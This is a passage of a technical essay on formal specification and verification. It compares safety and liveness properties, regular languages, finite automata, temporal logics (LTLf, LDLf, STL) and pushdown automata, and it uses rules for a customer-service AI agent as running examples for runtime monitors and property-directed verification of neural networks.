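Rozier calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems and supports this with two studies of automated air traffic control. In one, people spent over 100 hours preparing inputs for a model checker, a program that compares a model of the system with the specification, and the checker ran for less than 10 hours. In a larger follow-up, people spent over 1,000 hours preparing inputs for 1,620 checks. The checks took about 5 minutes each, or about 135 hours in total, so preparation took more than seven times as long.

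The hours spent preparing inputs covered a model of the system as well as the specification, and Rozier doesn't divide them between the two. Property-directed verification learns its model from the network, so it would need only part of that work. The comparison is also between people's time and machine time, which is cheaper, and it doesn't hold for every kind of analysis. Validation and fault-tree analysis took several hours per pair of model and specification, according to Rozier. If the researchers ran them on all 1,620 pairs, the machine time would exceed the 2,000 or so hours that people spent preparing inputs for the whole project.

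The reasons Rozier gives for the slow work are familiar outside aerospace, though aerospace may be an unusually demanding field. Some critical systems never get a formal set of requirements, and others get one only at the testing stage. Where documents do exist, a single sentence may describe how the system works, how it should behave and why it complies with the law, and someone has to separate these before writing any formulas. Rozier also cites estimates that 70 percent of faults enter in the early design phases and that removing one at the end costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early.

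*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review of 38 studies, also concludes that specification is the bottleneck, mainly because language models often get the meaning wrong when they translate requirements into a formal language. Only 8 of the 38 studies work mainly on specification, compared with 15 on verification. This suggests that specification is neglected, but a count of papers doesn't measure how much work specification takes. Researchers might write few papers about a step because it is hard or unglamorous, or because it gives them no trouble.

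The count is also uncertain. When three of the survey's authors screened a new set of search results, they unanimously excluded three of the eight specification studies because these deal with translation into temporal logic in general and involve no agent. Another of the eight, *Constitutional AI*, does not produce a formal specification, since its principles are in English and guide a model's training. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

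The best counterexample to the bottleneck claim is local robustness, or robustness around one particular input. Seshia, Desai and colleagues specify in a single line that a change smaller than a bound β does not turn the output into one of the wrong answers. The same line works for any classifier. A program can fill in the inputs from a data set to produce thousands of specifications without further human effort, but each one gives the verifier a problem that is usually NP-complete. Solving these problems clearly takes longer than writing the specifications. By contrast, a specification in *SpecGuard* for Punycode, a method of encoding text, is about 190 lines long because it has to include the general encoding algorithm.

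Local robustness is easy to write partly because it requires so little. It assumes the answer on the original input is correct and treats every mistake as equally serious. Seshia and colleagues argue that this kind of robustness is not enough by itself, since some misclassifications matter far more than others to the surrounding system. Stating which ones matter would take the work that the one-line formula avoids.

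So the claim holds for requirements that are specific to an application, provided that they can be checked efficiently once written down. The identity rule is one such requirement. Its automaton has three states and takes a few minutes to write, but someone with the authority to decide what a task is has to choose among 28 versions. Property-directed verification averaged 21 seconds in its main experiment, so even a short discussion about which version to use would take longer than the check.

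The claim fails for generic requirements such as local robustness, where a program can write the specifications and verification is the harder step. It also fails where the rule is simple but the system is too large to verify. None of the methods described so far could prove that a large language model always follows the identity rule. Kamath and colleagues avoid the need for such a proof by checking each tool call before it runs. In their tests, this raised compliance from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Because these checks are so easy to run, the quality of the rules again becomes the main concern. For perception, comparing the effort of the two steps makes little sense, because nobody knows how to write a formula for "contains a stop sign", even with unlimited time.

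## Which safety properties are regular languages?

Each version of the identity rule has an automaton with three states. Some requirements that are just as short in English have no finite automaton, such as the rule that an agent's refunds must never outnumber its approvals. A program can easily check this rule on a single run, but property-directed verification can't use it as it stands because the inclusion check needs an automaton. Whether a requirement has a finite automaton depends on how much of the past one must remember to judge what comes next.

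### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his first example of safety, a producer and a consumer share a buffer with room for b messages. The producer must never put a message into a full buffer, and the consumer must never take one from an empty buffer. One liveness property is that a program with correct input eventually stops.

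In this sense, "safety" need not involve harm. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, says he took the names "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, a notation for modelling concurrent processes. "The agent never logs out" is a safety property, although it would worry a security team. "If a customer reports a stolen card, the agent eventually blocks it" protects the customer, but it is a liveness property. However, Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, observes that the properties safety-critical systems have to enforce are mostly safety properties in the technical sense.

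Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give the formal definition that most later work uses. If a run breaks a safety property, there must be an identifiable point at which the violation becomes irreparable. For a property P, which is a set of runs, this means:

for every run w outside P, some initial part u of w has no continuation in P.

The initial part u is a bad prefix. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, illustrate the idea with a cash machine that must not pay out before someone has entered a correct PIN. If the machine pays out too early, the run up to and including the payment is a bad prefix, because entering the PIN afterwards doesn't undo the violation.

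Both of these works define safety for infinite sequences. For finite runs, such as an agent's logs, a simpler equivalent definition is that P is a safety property exactly when every initial part of an allowed run is also allowed. If P is a safety property, every forbidden run begins with a bad prefix, and no allowed run can begin with one, so a forbidden run can't be the initial part of an allowed run. Conversely, if every initial part of an allowed run is allowed, a forbidden run has no allowed continuation, so it is itself a bad prefix. The bad prefixes of a safety property on finite runs are therefore exactly the runs that break it.

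### How much of the past matters

Katoen (2019), in *Verifying Regular Properties*, calls a safety property regular if its bad prefixes form a regular language. For finite runs, this is the same as requiring that the allowed runs form a regular language, because swapping the accepting and rejecting states of a DFA for one set gives a DFA for the other.

The simplest safety properties are invariants, such as "never make a refund", which set a condition on each moment separately. Katoen notes that every invariant is regular, since a bad prefix consists of any number of moments at which the condition holds, one at which it fails, and then anything. Baier and Katoen give an example that needs slightly more memory, a traffic light in which each red phase must come immediately after a yellow one. An automaton for this property has to remember whether the last phase was yellow.

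The general test for regularity is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the classical result behind L*. Two pasts (runs read so far) belong to different groups if some continuation is allowed after only one of them, as in the L* table. A language is regular exactly when it has finitely many such groups.

If two runs lead a DFA to the same state, then for every continuation it accepts both or rejects both, so a DFA with ten states can distinguish at most ten groups of pasts. Conversely, if there are finitely many groups, they can serve as the states of a DFA. Extending two pasts in the same group by the same action keeps them in the same group, because any continuation that separated the extended pasts would, with that action in front, have separated the original ones. Each group and action therefore determine the next group, which defines the transition function. A group is an accepting state if its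 runs are allowed.

Three rules for the customer-service agent show how this works:

- No read before the first login. The groups are the pasts with no login yet, those with a login, and those in which a read came too early. That makes three states. The stricter policy of reading only while logged in also needs three.
- At most three refunds. The past matters only through the number of refunds, which can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or too many, so there are five states.
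- No refund after a logout. An automaton has to remember whether there has been a logout and whether a refund has followed it, which takes three states. If a new login makes refunds permissible again, the transitions change but the number of states doesn't.

The last rule has the same form as a policy in Schneider's paper that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Schneider studied what a security mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. He proved that it can enforce only safety properties, because it must decide from the run so far and cannot wait to see whether a later step would make the run acceptable. Basin et al. (2012) give access-control policies that depend on the history of actions as an example of this class, and the rule about reads and logins is such a policy.

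Schneider specifies these policies with security automata. A security automaton has no *violated* state. If no transition exists for the next action, the mechanism halts the program. His automaton for the file policy therefore has two states, where a complete DFA has three. More importantly, unlike a DFA, a security automaton may have infinitely many states, which Schneider allows because some safety properties require them. One example is the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. With a finite alphabet, a safety property is regular exactly when a security automaton with finitely many states can specify it.

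### Counting refunds and approvals

The rule that refunds must never outnumber approvals is a safety property because once refunds exceed approvals, later approvals can't undo the unauthorised payment. This depends on the rule applying at every point in the run. If it compared the totals only at the end, a late approval would repair the violation, and the rule would no longer be a safety property.

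The rule isn't regular. Suppose one run consists of m approvals and another of n approvals, where m is smaller than n. If n refunds follow each run, the one with n approvals still satisfies the rule, but the one with m approvals breaks it at refund m + 1. An automaton that checks the rule must therefore distinguish every possible number of approvals from every other. There are infinitely many, so no finite automaton can check the rule.

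Suppose an automaton with ten states could check the rule. The eleven runs with 0 to 10 approvals end in at most ten states, so at least two of them end in the same state, say the runs with 4 and 7 approvals. If seven refunds follow, the automaton must accept both runs or reject both, but only the run with 7 approvals satisfies the rule.

In Baier and Katoen's version of this property, a vending machine must never have dispensed more drinks than it has received coins. Katoen lists it as a non-regular safety property.

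The rule becomes regular if it allows at most a fixed number k of unused approvals at any time. The automaton has one state for each number of unused approvals from 0 to k. An approval moves it up by one and a refund moves it down by one. A refund at 0 or an approval at k leads to *violated*, which brings the total to k + 2 states. Lamport's buffer works the same way, with "put" in place of "approve" and "take" in place of "refund", so its rule has b + 2 states.

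The bounded rule is stricter than the original. With k = 10, a network that accepts only runs within the bound can't accept an unauthorised refund, but a network that accepts eleven approvals in a row fails the check even if it counts correctly. Schneider similarly warns that a mechanism enforcing a stronger policy than the intended one may stop executions that the intended policy allows.

A looser automaton errs in the other direction. It counts up to 10 outstanding approvals and, if an eleventh becomes outstanding, accepts everything that follows. It has 13 states, one more than the strict version. Every counterexample to this specification violates the original rule, but the check misses any violation that occurs after the count has exceeded 10. A network that meets the strict specification therefore obeys the rule, and one that violates the loose specification breaks it. If a network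 violates the strict specification but meets the loose one, the two checks leave undecided whether it obeys the rule.

Schneider argues that finite memory is not a limitation in practice, because real systems already enforce their security policies with modest amounts of storage. This is convincing for a monitor, which can keep the number of outstanding approvals in a 64-bit counter that no company will ever fill. But an automaton with one state for each value of that counter would have about 18 quintillion states. A monitor stores only its current state, whereas an inclusion check may have to visit every state. A monitor can therefore easily enforce some rules whose automata are far too large for an automaton-based verifier.

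A rule that is not regular can still be provable. Lamport points out that any safety property can be turned into an invariant by adding variables that record enough about the past. The state of an automaton is one such variable, with finitely many values. Lamport's proof for the buffer uses two unbounded imaginary counters, one for messages sent and one for messages received, and shows that each step of the program keeps their difference between 0 and b. Specification languages with counters, stacks or data values build on the same idea.

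### Requirements that a later action can fulfil

"A logout eventually follows every login" is regular but not a safety property. It is regular because an automaton with two states, *closed* (accepting) and *open* (rejecting), recognizes it. A login leads to *open*, a logout leads to *closed*, and other actions don't change the state. It is not a safety property because the automaton rejects the run "login" but accepts "login logout", and a safety property that allows a run must also allow every initial part of it.

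In Alpern and Schneider's terms, this is a liveness property, because every finite run can be extended to satisfy it by adding a single logout. They treat a terminated program as one that repeats its final state forever, so a program that stops after a login with no later logout violates the property, even though the violation can't be traced to any particular step.

A program can determine whether a regular language is a safety property from its automaton. It first removes the states that no run can reach. The language is a safety property if no path then leads from a rejecting state to an accepting one. The login policy passes this test because no transition leads out of *violated*. The automaton for logouts fails because a logout leads from *open* to *closed*.

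Many requirements combine both types. Suppose the agent may read only while logged in and must also close every session. The original policy automaton can express this if we make its logged-in state, *in*, rejecting. A run that ends during a session then fails, but a later logout can still repair it. A run with an unauthorised read fails permanently. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

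A monitor can enforce only the safety part of a property. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the automaton forbids the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it doesn't prevent the seller from stopping altogether. Guaranteed delivery is not a safety property, because a delivery could still follow any finite run without one.

Adding a deadline can turn a requirement that is not a safety property into one that is. Schneider's example is the requirement that nobody waits forever for a resource, which becomes a safety property when the wait is limited to a fixed number of seconds. For the agent, one might require a logout within ten actions of every login. The automaton has to remember whether a session is open and, if so, how many actions remain. This takes twelve states: one for no open session, ten for the countdown and *violated*. Schneider adds that a monitor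 can enforce a limit on steps but not on seconds, because time keeps passing after a program is halted.

Another way is to make the end of the run an action. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that supervises the tool calls of language-model agents, uses a final call named "done", and its temporal requirements include obligations that the agent must fulfil before making that call. "Never call done during an open session" is a safety property with three states, and a monitor can block the call. The rule doesn't guarantee a logout, because the agent might never call "done".

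### Matching tags

The XML example in the property-directed verification papers shows what a regular approximation loses. An automaton can't check that tags nest correctly, for the same reason that it can't compare refunds with approvals. After n opening "author" tags, exactly n closing tags complete the document, so the automaton would need a different state for each n. Validity isn't a safety property either, because an unfinished document is invalid, but adding the right closing tags can make it valid.

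A weaker requirement is that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it. To check this, an automaton only has to remember which tag names still need a closing tag. With t names there are 2ᵗ possible sets of these, and the automaton accepts only when the set is empty. Khmelnitsky and colleagues give two sample documents with the tags "book" and "author". In one, the second opening "author" tag has no closing tag after it, so the document fails. In the other, two "author" tags open in succession and a single closing tag follows, so the document passes, although it isn't valid XML.

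Every valid document meets the weaker requirement, so a network that violates it must have accepted an invalid document. A network can meet the requirement and still be unable to count tags, and it may accept closing tags with no opening tag or a "book" element that closes before the "author" element inside it.

With only one tag name, a nonempty document meets the weaker requirement if its last tag is a closing tag, because that tag comes after every opening tag. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tags, 512 end this way, but only 42 are correctly nested. The weaker requirement therefore allows 470 invalid sequences.

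A larger automaton can narrow the gap by tracking nesting exactly down to a chosen depth and accepting everything once a document goes deeper. Every counterexample would still be genuine, and the check would catch all errors in documents that stay within the limit. However, the automaton would need a separate state for each possible list of open tags. With ten names and a depth of five, there are 111,111 such lists, compared with 1,024 states for the weaker requirement.

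### Regular but too large

A finite automaton can still have far too many states to use. Suppose the agent serves n customers at once, each logged in or out, and the agent may read a customer's record only while that customer is logged in. The alphabet now has separate login, logout and read actions for each customer.

The DFA must distinguish any two different sets of logged-in customers, because at least one customer belongs to only one of them, and reading that customer's record is allowed in one case and forbidden in the other. There are 2ⁿ sets for n customers, so the smallest DFA has 2ⁿ + 1 states, including *violated*. Ten customers require 1,025 states, and twenty require more than a million. If the number of customers is unlimited, the alphabet is infinite and ordinary finite automata no longer apply.

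With five customers, the rule already needs 33 states, more than any of the random automata in the main test of property-directed verification.

Published rules for agents have the same structure. *Soteria* (2026), which verifies the plans of language-model agents, includes the rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only after retrieving the same reservation. This rule takes one line as a logical formula over a variable x, however many reservations there are, but a DFA for n reservations has 2ⁿ + 1 states because the agent may have retrieved any subset of them.

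Automata for rules about order can grow even faster. Alpern and Schneider list "first come, first served" among their safety properties. An automaton for this property must track the order in which the waiting customers arrived. If there are ten customers and each can have at most one open request, there are 9,864,101 possible queues.

The login rule can be checked with much smaller automata. Schneider recommends writing a policy as a collection of small policies and rejecting a run if any of them rejects it. Here, each customer gets a three-state automaton that ignores actions concerning other customers. Twenty customers then need twenty of these automata, and a network meets the whole rule exactly when it meets the rule for each customer.

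The automaton for the bad prefixes can instead be nondeterministic, meaning it may have several possible starting states or next states. It can guess at the start which customer's record the agent will misuse and then follow only that customer. This takes 2n + 1 states for n customers, or 41 for twenty. According to Katoen, a finite system can be checked against such an automaton in time proportional to the product of their sizes, without first making the automaton deterministic.

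These methods shrink the specification but not the surrogate automaton. L* learns DFAs, and the smallest DFA for the language of a network that tracks all twenty customers correctly has over a million states. L* may find a violation while its hypothesis is still small. But if the network satisfies the rule, L* may have to learn a very large automaton before random sampling stops finding differences between the automaton and the network.

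### Twelve requirements compared

The table gives the number of states in the smallest complete DFA, including the *violated* state if there is one. In the rows about tags, t is the number of different names.

| Requirement | Safety? | Regular? | Reason | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never make a refund | Yes | Yes | Each action can be judged separately | 2 |
| No read while logged out | Yes | Yes | Only the current login status matters | 3 |
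| No refund after a logout | Yes | Yes | One past event matters | 3 |
| At most three refunds | Yes | Yes | The count stops mattering after the fourth | 5 |
| A logout within ten actions of every login | Yes | Yes | The countdown has a fixed length | 12 |
| Refunds never outnumber approvals, with at most k approvals outstanding | Yes | Yes | The difference stays between 0 and k | k + 2 |
| No read of a record unless that customer is logged in, for n customers | Yes | Yes | Every set of logged-in customers matters | 2ⁿ + 1 |
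| Refunds never outnumber approvals | Yes | No | The difference has no limit | Infinitely many |
| A logout eventually follows every login | No | Yes | A later logout repairs the run | 2 |
| No read while logged out, and no session open at the end | No | Yes | A later logout can repair an open session | 3 |
| Every opening tag has a closing tag of the same name after it | No | Yes | Only the set of waiting names matters | 2ᵗ |
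| Tags nest correctly | No | No | Closing tags can complete a document, and depth has no limit | Infinitely many |

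## How do temporal logics compare with finite automata?

Someone writing an automaton has to work out in advance what its states must record, whereas someone using temporal logic states the order of events and a compiler chooses the states. Property-directed verification can use either, because Khmelnitsky and colleagues assume that a program has already turned the requirement into a DFA, whether it was written as a regular expression or a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula.

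LTL was first proposed for concurrent programs and describes runs that never end, but an agent's log ends. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines what the same formulas mean on finite runs, and calls this version LTLf.

### Formulas on finite runs

An LTLf formula is true or false at each position of a single run, unlike formulas in probabilistic temporal logics, which limit how likely an event is. The name of an action is true wherever that action occurs. Formulas can be combined with "and", "or", "not" and → (if ... then), and two basic operators look ahead:

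- *next* φ is true at a position if another position follows and φ is true there.
- φ *until* ψ is true at a position if ψ is true there or later, and φ is true at every position from the current one up to that point.

*Eventually* φ abbreviates "true until φ", and *always* φ abbreviates "not eventually not φ". A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first position. The empty run has no first position, so whoever writes the specification must decide separately whether to allow it.

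Three of the customer-service policies look like this:

| Policy | Formula |
|---|---|
| No refund after a logout | always (logout → always not refund) |
| A logout eventually follows every login | always (login → eventually logout) |
| No read while logged out | W and always (logout → W), where W is "(not read until login) or always not read" |

The third formula is clumsy because it has to forbid reads in two places, before the first login and after each logout. Past operators make it shorter. *Once* φ means that φ is true now or was true earlier, and φ *since* ψ means that ψ was true at some point up to now and φ has been true at every position after it. The policy becomes

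always (read → (not logout since login)).

At every read, there must have been a login with no logout after it.

Some familiar formulas change meaning when runs are finite. On an infinite run, "always eventually logout" requires the agent to log out infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite run it requires only that the last action be a logout.

The *next* operator can also cause mistakes on finite runs. Suppose a refund must not come immediately after a login. The formula "always (login → next not refund)" rejects the run "login", because no position follows the login, but it accepts "login read". Since adding an action can turn a rejected run into an accepted one, the formula does not express a safety property. The formula "always (login → not next refund)" accepts both runs and does express a safety property. The two formulas are equivalent on infinite runs.

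### What LTLf leaves out

Every LTLf formula describes a regular language, but some regular languages have no LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi recall the classical result that LTLf captures exactly the star-free languages. These are the languages one can build from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement (all runs that do not match), without the Kleene star.

Many expressions that contain a star still describe star-free languages. For example, "any number of actions, none of them a refund" is the complement of "anything, then a refund, then anything", and "anything" is the complement of the empty language, so neither needs a star. The expression for the login policy in the first section has five stars, but the policy is star-free because it has an LTLf formula.

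The standard example of a regular language that is not star-free is the set of runs of even length. A DFA needs two states for it, but no LTLf formula can express it. In a run that consists entirely of reads, a formula's truth at any position can depend only on how many reads are left. Without *next*, a formula has the same value however many are left, and each nested *next* lets it detect the end of the run one position sooner. A formula with five nested *next* operators therefore has the same value on every run of six or more reads. Every formula has some such limit, beyond which it cannot distinguish even lengths from odd ones.

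Khmelnitsky et al. also used this language, which they call the "modulo-2 language", to test property-directed verification, and trained networks on it for their robustness experiments. A verifier that accepted only LTLf specifications could not check whether such a network had learned its training language.

A rule in an agent's policies can have an automaton but no LTLf formula when it counts in cycles. "At most ten refunds between logouts" has an LTLf formula because the count is bounded. "Log out after the 10th, 20th, 30th refund and so on, before making another" has no LTLf formula if logouts at other times don't restart the count. An automaton for this rule needs only 12 states: ten for the position in the cycle, one for when a logout is due, and *violated*.

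De Giacomo and Vardi close the gap with linear dynamic logic on finite runs (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at a position if some stretch of the run starting there matches the expression ρ and φ is true at the position immediately after the stretch. [ρ]φ requires φ to be true after every such stretch. With "true" for any single action, a semicolon for concatenation and *Last* for a formula that is true only at the final position, the nonempty runs of even length are

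⟨true; (true; true)∗⟩ Last.

The stretch covers an odd number of actions, and the final action makes the total even.

LDLf captures exactly the regular languages. Deciding whether any run satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf, so LDLf's extra expressive power doesn't raise the worst-case complexity of this problem. Adding complement and intersection to regular expressions would also make them easier to write, but checking whether such an expression matches anything can take more time than any fixed tower of exponentials in the expression's length.

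The paper's general rule translates an expression ρ into LDLf as ⟨ρ⟩Last, which is off by one action because ρ matches only the part of the run before the final action. For example, the translation of (true; true)∗ accepts runs of odd length instead of even length. The rule is easy to correct, so the theorem still holds, but a compiler that used the rule as printed would check the wrong property.

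### From formula to automaton

A compiler can build an automaton by tracking what the rest of the run must still satisfy. "Always φ" requires φ now and "always φ" for whatever remains. "Eventually φ" requires either φ now or a non-empty remainder that satisfies "eventually φ".

Let A be the formula "always (logout → always not refund)" and B its inner part, "always not refund". The automaton starts in state A and stays there until a logout, which adds the obligation B and moves it to the state "A and B". In that state, a refund contradicts B and moves the automaton to a third state, "false", while any other action leaves the state unchanged. No other combinations of obligations appear, so the automaton is complete. It has the same three states as the one built by hand in the previous section.

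A state accepts if its obligations hold when no input remains. "Always" holds in that case, so A and "A and B" both accept. An outstanding "eventually" fails, so the state after an unclosed login rejects in the automaton for the second policy.

Larger formulas can produce far more states. With n subformulas there can be 2ⁿ sets of obligations, and an "or" or an "until" may leave a choice between several sets. A nondeterministic automaton accepts if any sequence of choices works, so each of its states can be a single set. A DFA has to track all the possible sets at once, so each of its states is a collection of sets, and there can be 2 to the power 2ⁿ of these. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that the DFA for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's size.

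*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) describes a language that causes this growth. A run lists codes of n binary digits, followed by a marker and one final code, which must match a code from the list. A formula can compare an earlier code with the final one digit by digit, and its length grows only with the square of n. A DFA, however, must record which codes have appeared before the marker, so it needs a separate state for each possible set of codes. For n = 5 there are 32 possible codes, so the DFA needs more than four billion states.

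The inclusion check can avoid part of this computation. It needs an automaton for the forbidden runs, which a compiler can build by negating the formula and translating the result into a nondeterministic automaton, at most exponentially larger than the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi also consider determinisation feasible in practice for finite runs.

Formulas that use only past operators are easier to compile into automata. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true one step earlier. A program therefore needs to store only one bit per subformula, so a formula with n subformulas gives an automaton with at most 2ⁿ states. Two bits are enough for the login policy, one for whether the agent is logged in and one for whether it has already broken the rule.

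Past and future formulas on finite runs can express the same properties, but translating from one form to the other may cancel the saving. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues therefore warn in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020) that the property has to be written in past form from the start. *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues) shows that each form can be exponentially shorter than the other. The rule about codes is shorter in future form. Its DFA has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, so any past formula for it must be at least roughly 2ⁿ long.

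### Safety formulas and monitors

Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete, but Kupferman and Vardi describe two forms of formula that are guaranteed to express one. The first allows only *always* and *next* as temporal operators and applies "not" only to basic propositions, such as action names. On finite runs, *next* must be the weak version, which is true at the last position. The second form is "always φ", where φ refers only to the present and the past. Every safety property that LTL can express can be written in this second form.

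This form suits a runtime monitor, which has to decide from the run so far. Before each action, the monitor updates its bits as if the action had happened and blocks the action if φ would become false.

Safety properties are also easier to verify. To find a violation of a general LTL property, a model checker looks for a cycle that the system could repeat forever. For a safety property, it needs only a path to a bad state. The counterexample is then a finite run, which Kupferman and Vardi say is often more helpful to the user than an infinite one.

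A safety property can still have an awkward formula. Consider this variant of their example, read over infinite runs:

always (not refund or (next read and next not read)).

No action can be both a read and not a read, so the formula forbids all refunds. A monitor that only unfolds the formula would let a refund through, record two contradictory requirements for the next action, and report the violation one action too late. Kupferman and Vardi call such formulas "accidentally safe". For "pathologically safe" formulas, unfolding may never reveal a violation. Kupferman and Vardi expect neither kind to be common in practice, and recommend telling users when a formula is pathologically safe, because it is needlessly complicated.

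An automaton that detects every bad prefix of an LTL formula over infinite runs can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, even if it is nondeterministic. Kupferman and Vardi therefore use an automaton that detects at least one bad prefix of every violating run. For natural safety formulas, this automaton is no harder to build than the usual exponential one. Missing some bad prefixes matters little to a verifier, which needs only one counterexample. It may matter more to a monitor meant to stop a payment, because the prefix it detects may already include the payment.

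### The shapes people use

Temporal logic formulas soon become hard to read. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) use five nested *until* operators to say in LTL that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. They propose a catalogue of patterns with ready-made formulas. Each pattern is combined with a scope, such as the whole run or the part after some event.

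To test whether a small catalogue was enough, they collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. Of these, 511 (92 percent) matched one of their eight patterns. The most common were response (one event must follow another), with 245 specifications; universality (a condition holds throughout), with 119; and absence (an event never occurs), with 85. About four in five specifications applied to the whole run. A typical specification, from the property specification patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*, requires a lift to arrive with its doors open after someone presses the landing button.

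Two of the agent's policies fit the catalogue directly. "No refund after a logout" is absence with an "after" scope, and "a logout eventually follows every login" is response over the whole run. This second pattern is the most common one, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it is not a safety property.

Patterns can still be misapplied. The requirement "no read before the first login" needs the precedence pattern, under which a login must come before any read. Absence of reads with the scope "before login" is too weak. In this catalogue, a specification is true if the event that ends its scope never occurs, so an agent that reads records and never logs in would pass.

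The survey is good evidence that a few patterns cover most of what specialists write, but weaker evidence about what they need. Of the 555 specifications, 304 came from Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students, although the most common patterns ranked the same among the other 251. All the specifications were written for existing tools, so requirements that those tools could not express were unlikely to appear. The catalogue may also have influenced its users. Among the 304, the share of specifications limited to part of a run rose from 5 to 33 percent after the catalogue existed. About ten of the 555 were clearly wrong, because the formula either did not match its description or made no sense.

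### Infinite runs and continuous signals

A lift controller or a network protocol has no natural last action, so its specifications usually describe infinite runs. For infinite runs, the counterparts of the regular languages are the omega-regular languages, which Büchi automata recognise. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, like a DFA, but it accepts a run if it can visit accepting states infinitely often. Safety properties change little, but to refute "a logout eventually follows every login", a verifier now has to find a login followed by a cycle with no logout.

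Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025), in *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, tested whether recurrent networks can learn omega-regular languages. A network can't read an infinite run, so they used runs that consist of a finite part u followed by a finite part v repeated forever, and gave the network u, a separator and v. An omega-regular language is completely determined by the runs of this form that it contains, and the encodings of those runs form an ordinary regular language.

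They trained one network for each of 27 specifications of lifts, traffic lights and arbiters (which share a resource among competing users). The automata for these specifications had 3 to 105 states. The training sequences had up to 64 symbols and the test sequences up to 512. On the sequences longer than any in training, 25 of the 27 networks reached at least 98 percent accuracy, and the number of states made no significant difference. The other two scored 81.5 and 76.8 percent. Both were perfect on the training lengths and somewhat beyond, but their accuracy began to decline at lengths of 345 and 300 and then fell to chance level, so a test on shorter sequences would have missed the fault.

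The result comes from a single training run per task and covers only deterministic Büchi automata, which can't recognize every omega-regular language. It is an accuracy on samples, so it doesn't verify any of the networks. But since the encoded language is regular, property-directed verification could in principle check such a network against a DFA for that language.

Finite automata read symbols from a finite alphabet, but physical systems involve continuous quantities such as distance and temperature. Signal temporal logic (STL) handles these by using inequalities in place of action names. It keeps the operators *always*, *eventually* and *until*, and adds time limits to them. For example, an STL formula can require that a car's distance to the nearest object stay above 5 metres throughout the first 60 seconds.

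An STL formula can also give a number that shows how close the system came to a violation. If the formula requires a distance of at least 5 metres throughout a minute and the smallest distance was 6.2 metres, the margin is 1.2 metres. A negative margin means a violation. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, "eventually" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign.

An engineer can return to finite automata by sampling the signal at fixed intervals and recording only whether each inequality holds. The alphabet is then finite, and a formula with bounded time limits becomes an LTLf formula in which nested *next* operators count the samples. This record omits the margin by which each inequality holds or fails, and anything that happens between samples.

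## What changes when the specification language is richer than regular?

No finite automaton can check that refunds never outnumber approvals, but a program with one counter can check any log for this. Whether such a program is enough depends on the task. A runtime monitor only has to decide membership, which is whether one given run complies. Property-directed verification (PDV) has to decide inclusion for each hypothesis automaton, which is whether every run it accepts complies. A third task is to analyse the specification itself, for example to find out whether it forbids any run.

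For finite automata, programs can check membership, decide inclusion and carry out analysis. In richer languages, membership usually stays easy to check, but inclusion and analysis can become undecidable, which means that no program gives the right answer in every case.

### Adding a stack

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, a pile of tokens that it can read, add to or remove from only at the top. It suits requirements about nesting. Suppose an agent may start one procedure in the middle of another, such as an identity check during a complaint, but must finish the most recent one first. At each start, the automaton adds a token with the procedure's name. At each finish, it removes the top token if the names match and moves to *violated* if they don't. The same method can check that each closing XML tag matches the most recent open one.

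The refund rule needs only one kind of token. Each approval adds a token, each refund removes one, and a refund on an empty stack leads to *violated*. The height of the stack is the number of unused approvals, so the stack is a counter.

Both automata are deterministic, because the state, the next action and the top token always determine a single move, so checking a run takes one pass.

### Property-directed verification with a stack

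Khmelnitsky and colleagues chose finite automata because they are easy to compute with and still reasonably expressive. They did not extend their method to pushdown specifications, but the loop also works when the specification A is a deterministic pushdown automaton. The loop uses A only to check whether L(H) ⊆ L(A) for the current hypothesis H. The other steps compare H with the network.

As before, the check searches for a run that H accepts and A rejects. Swapping A's accepting and rejecting states still gives the complement, provided that A makes exactly one move per action. (A deterministic pushdown automaton that can also move without reading anything needs some preparation first, but the complement of its language is still a deterministic pushdown language.) The product of H and this complement needs only one stack, because H has none.

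The search itself has to change. A stack can have any height, so the product has infinitely many configurations, and the program can't visit them all. Instead, it builds a table of pairs of states. A pair (p, q) belongs in the table if some run leads from p to q, ends with the same stack it started with, and never removes any of the original tokens. The program fills in the table with these rules:

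1. Add (p, p) for every state p, and (p, q) for every action that leads from p to q without touching the stack.
2. If (p, q) and (q, r) are in the table, add (p, r).
3. If adding a token leads from p to p′, (p′, q′) is in the table, and removing the same token leads from q′ to q, add (p, q).

With n states there are at most n² pairs, so the procedure ends. The program can then compute which states are reachable and which symbols can be on top of the stack in each.

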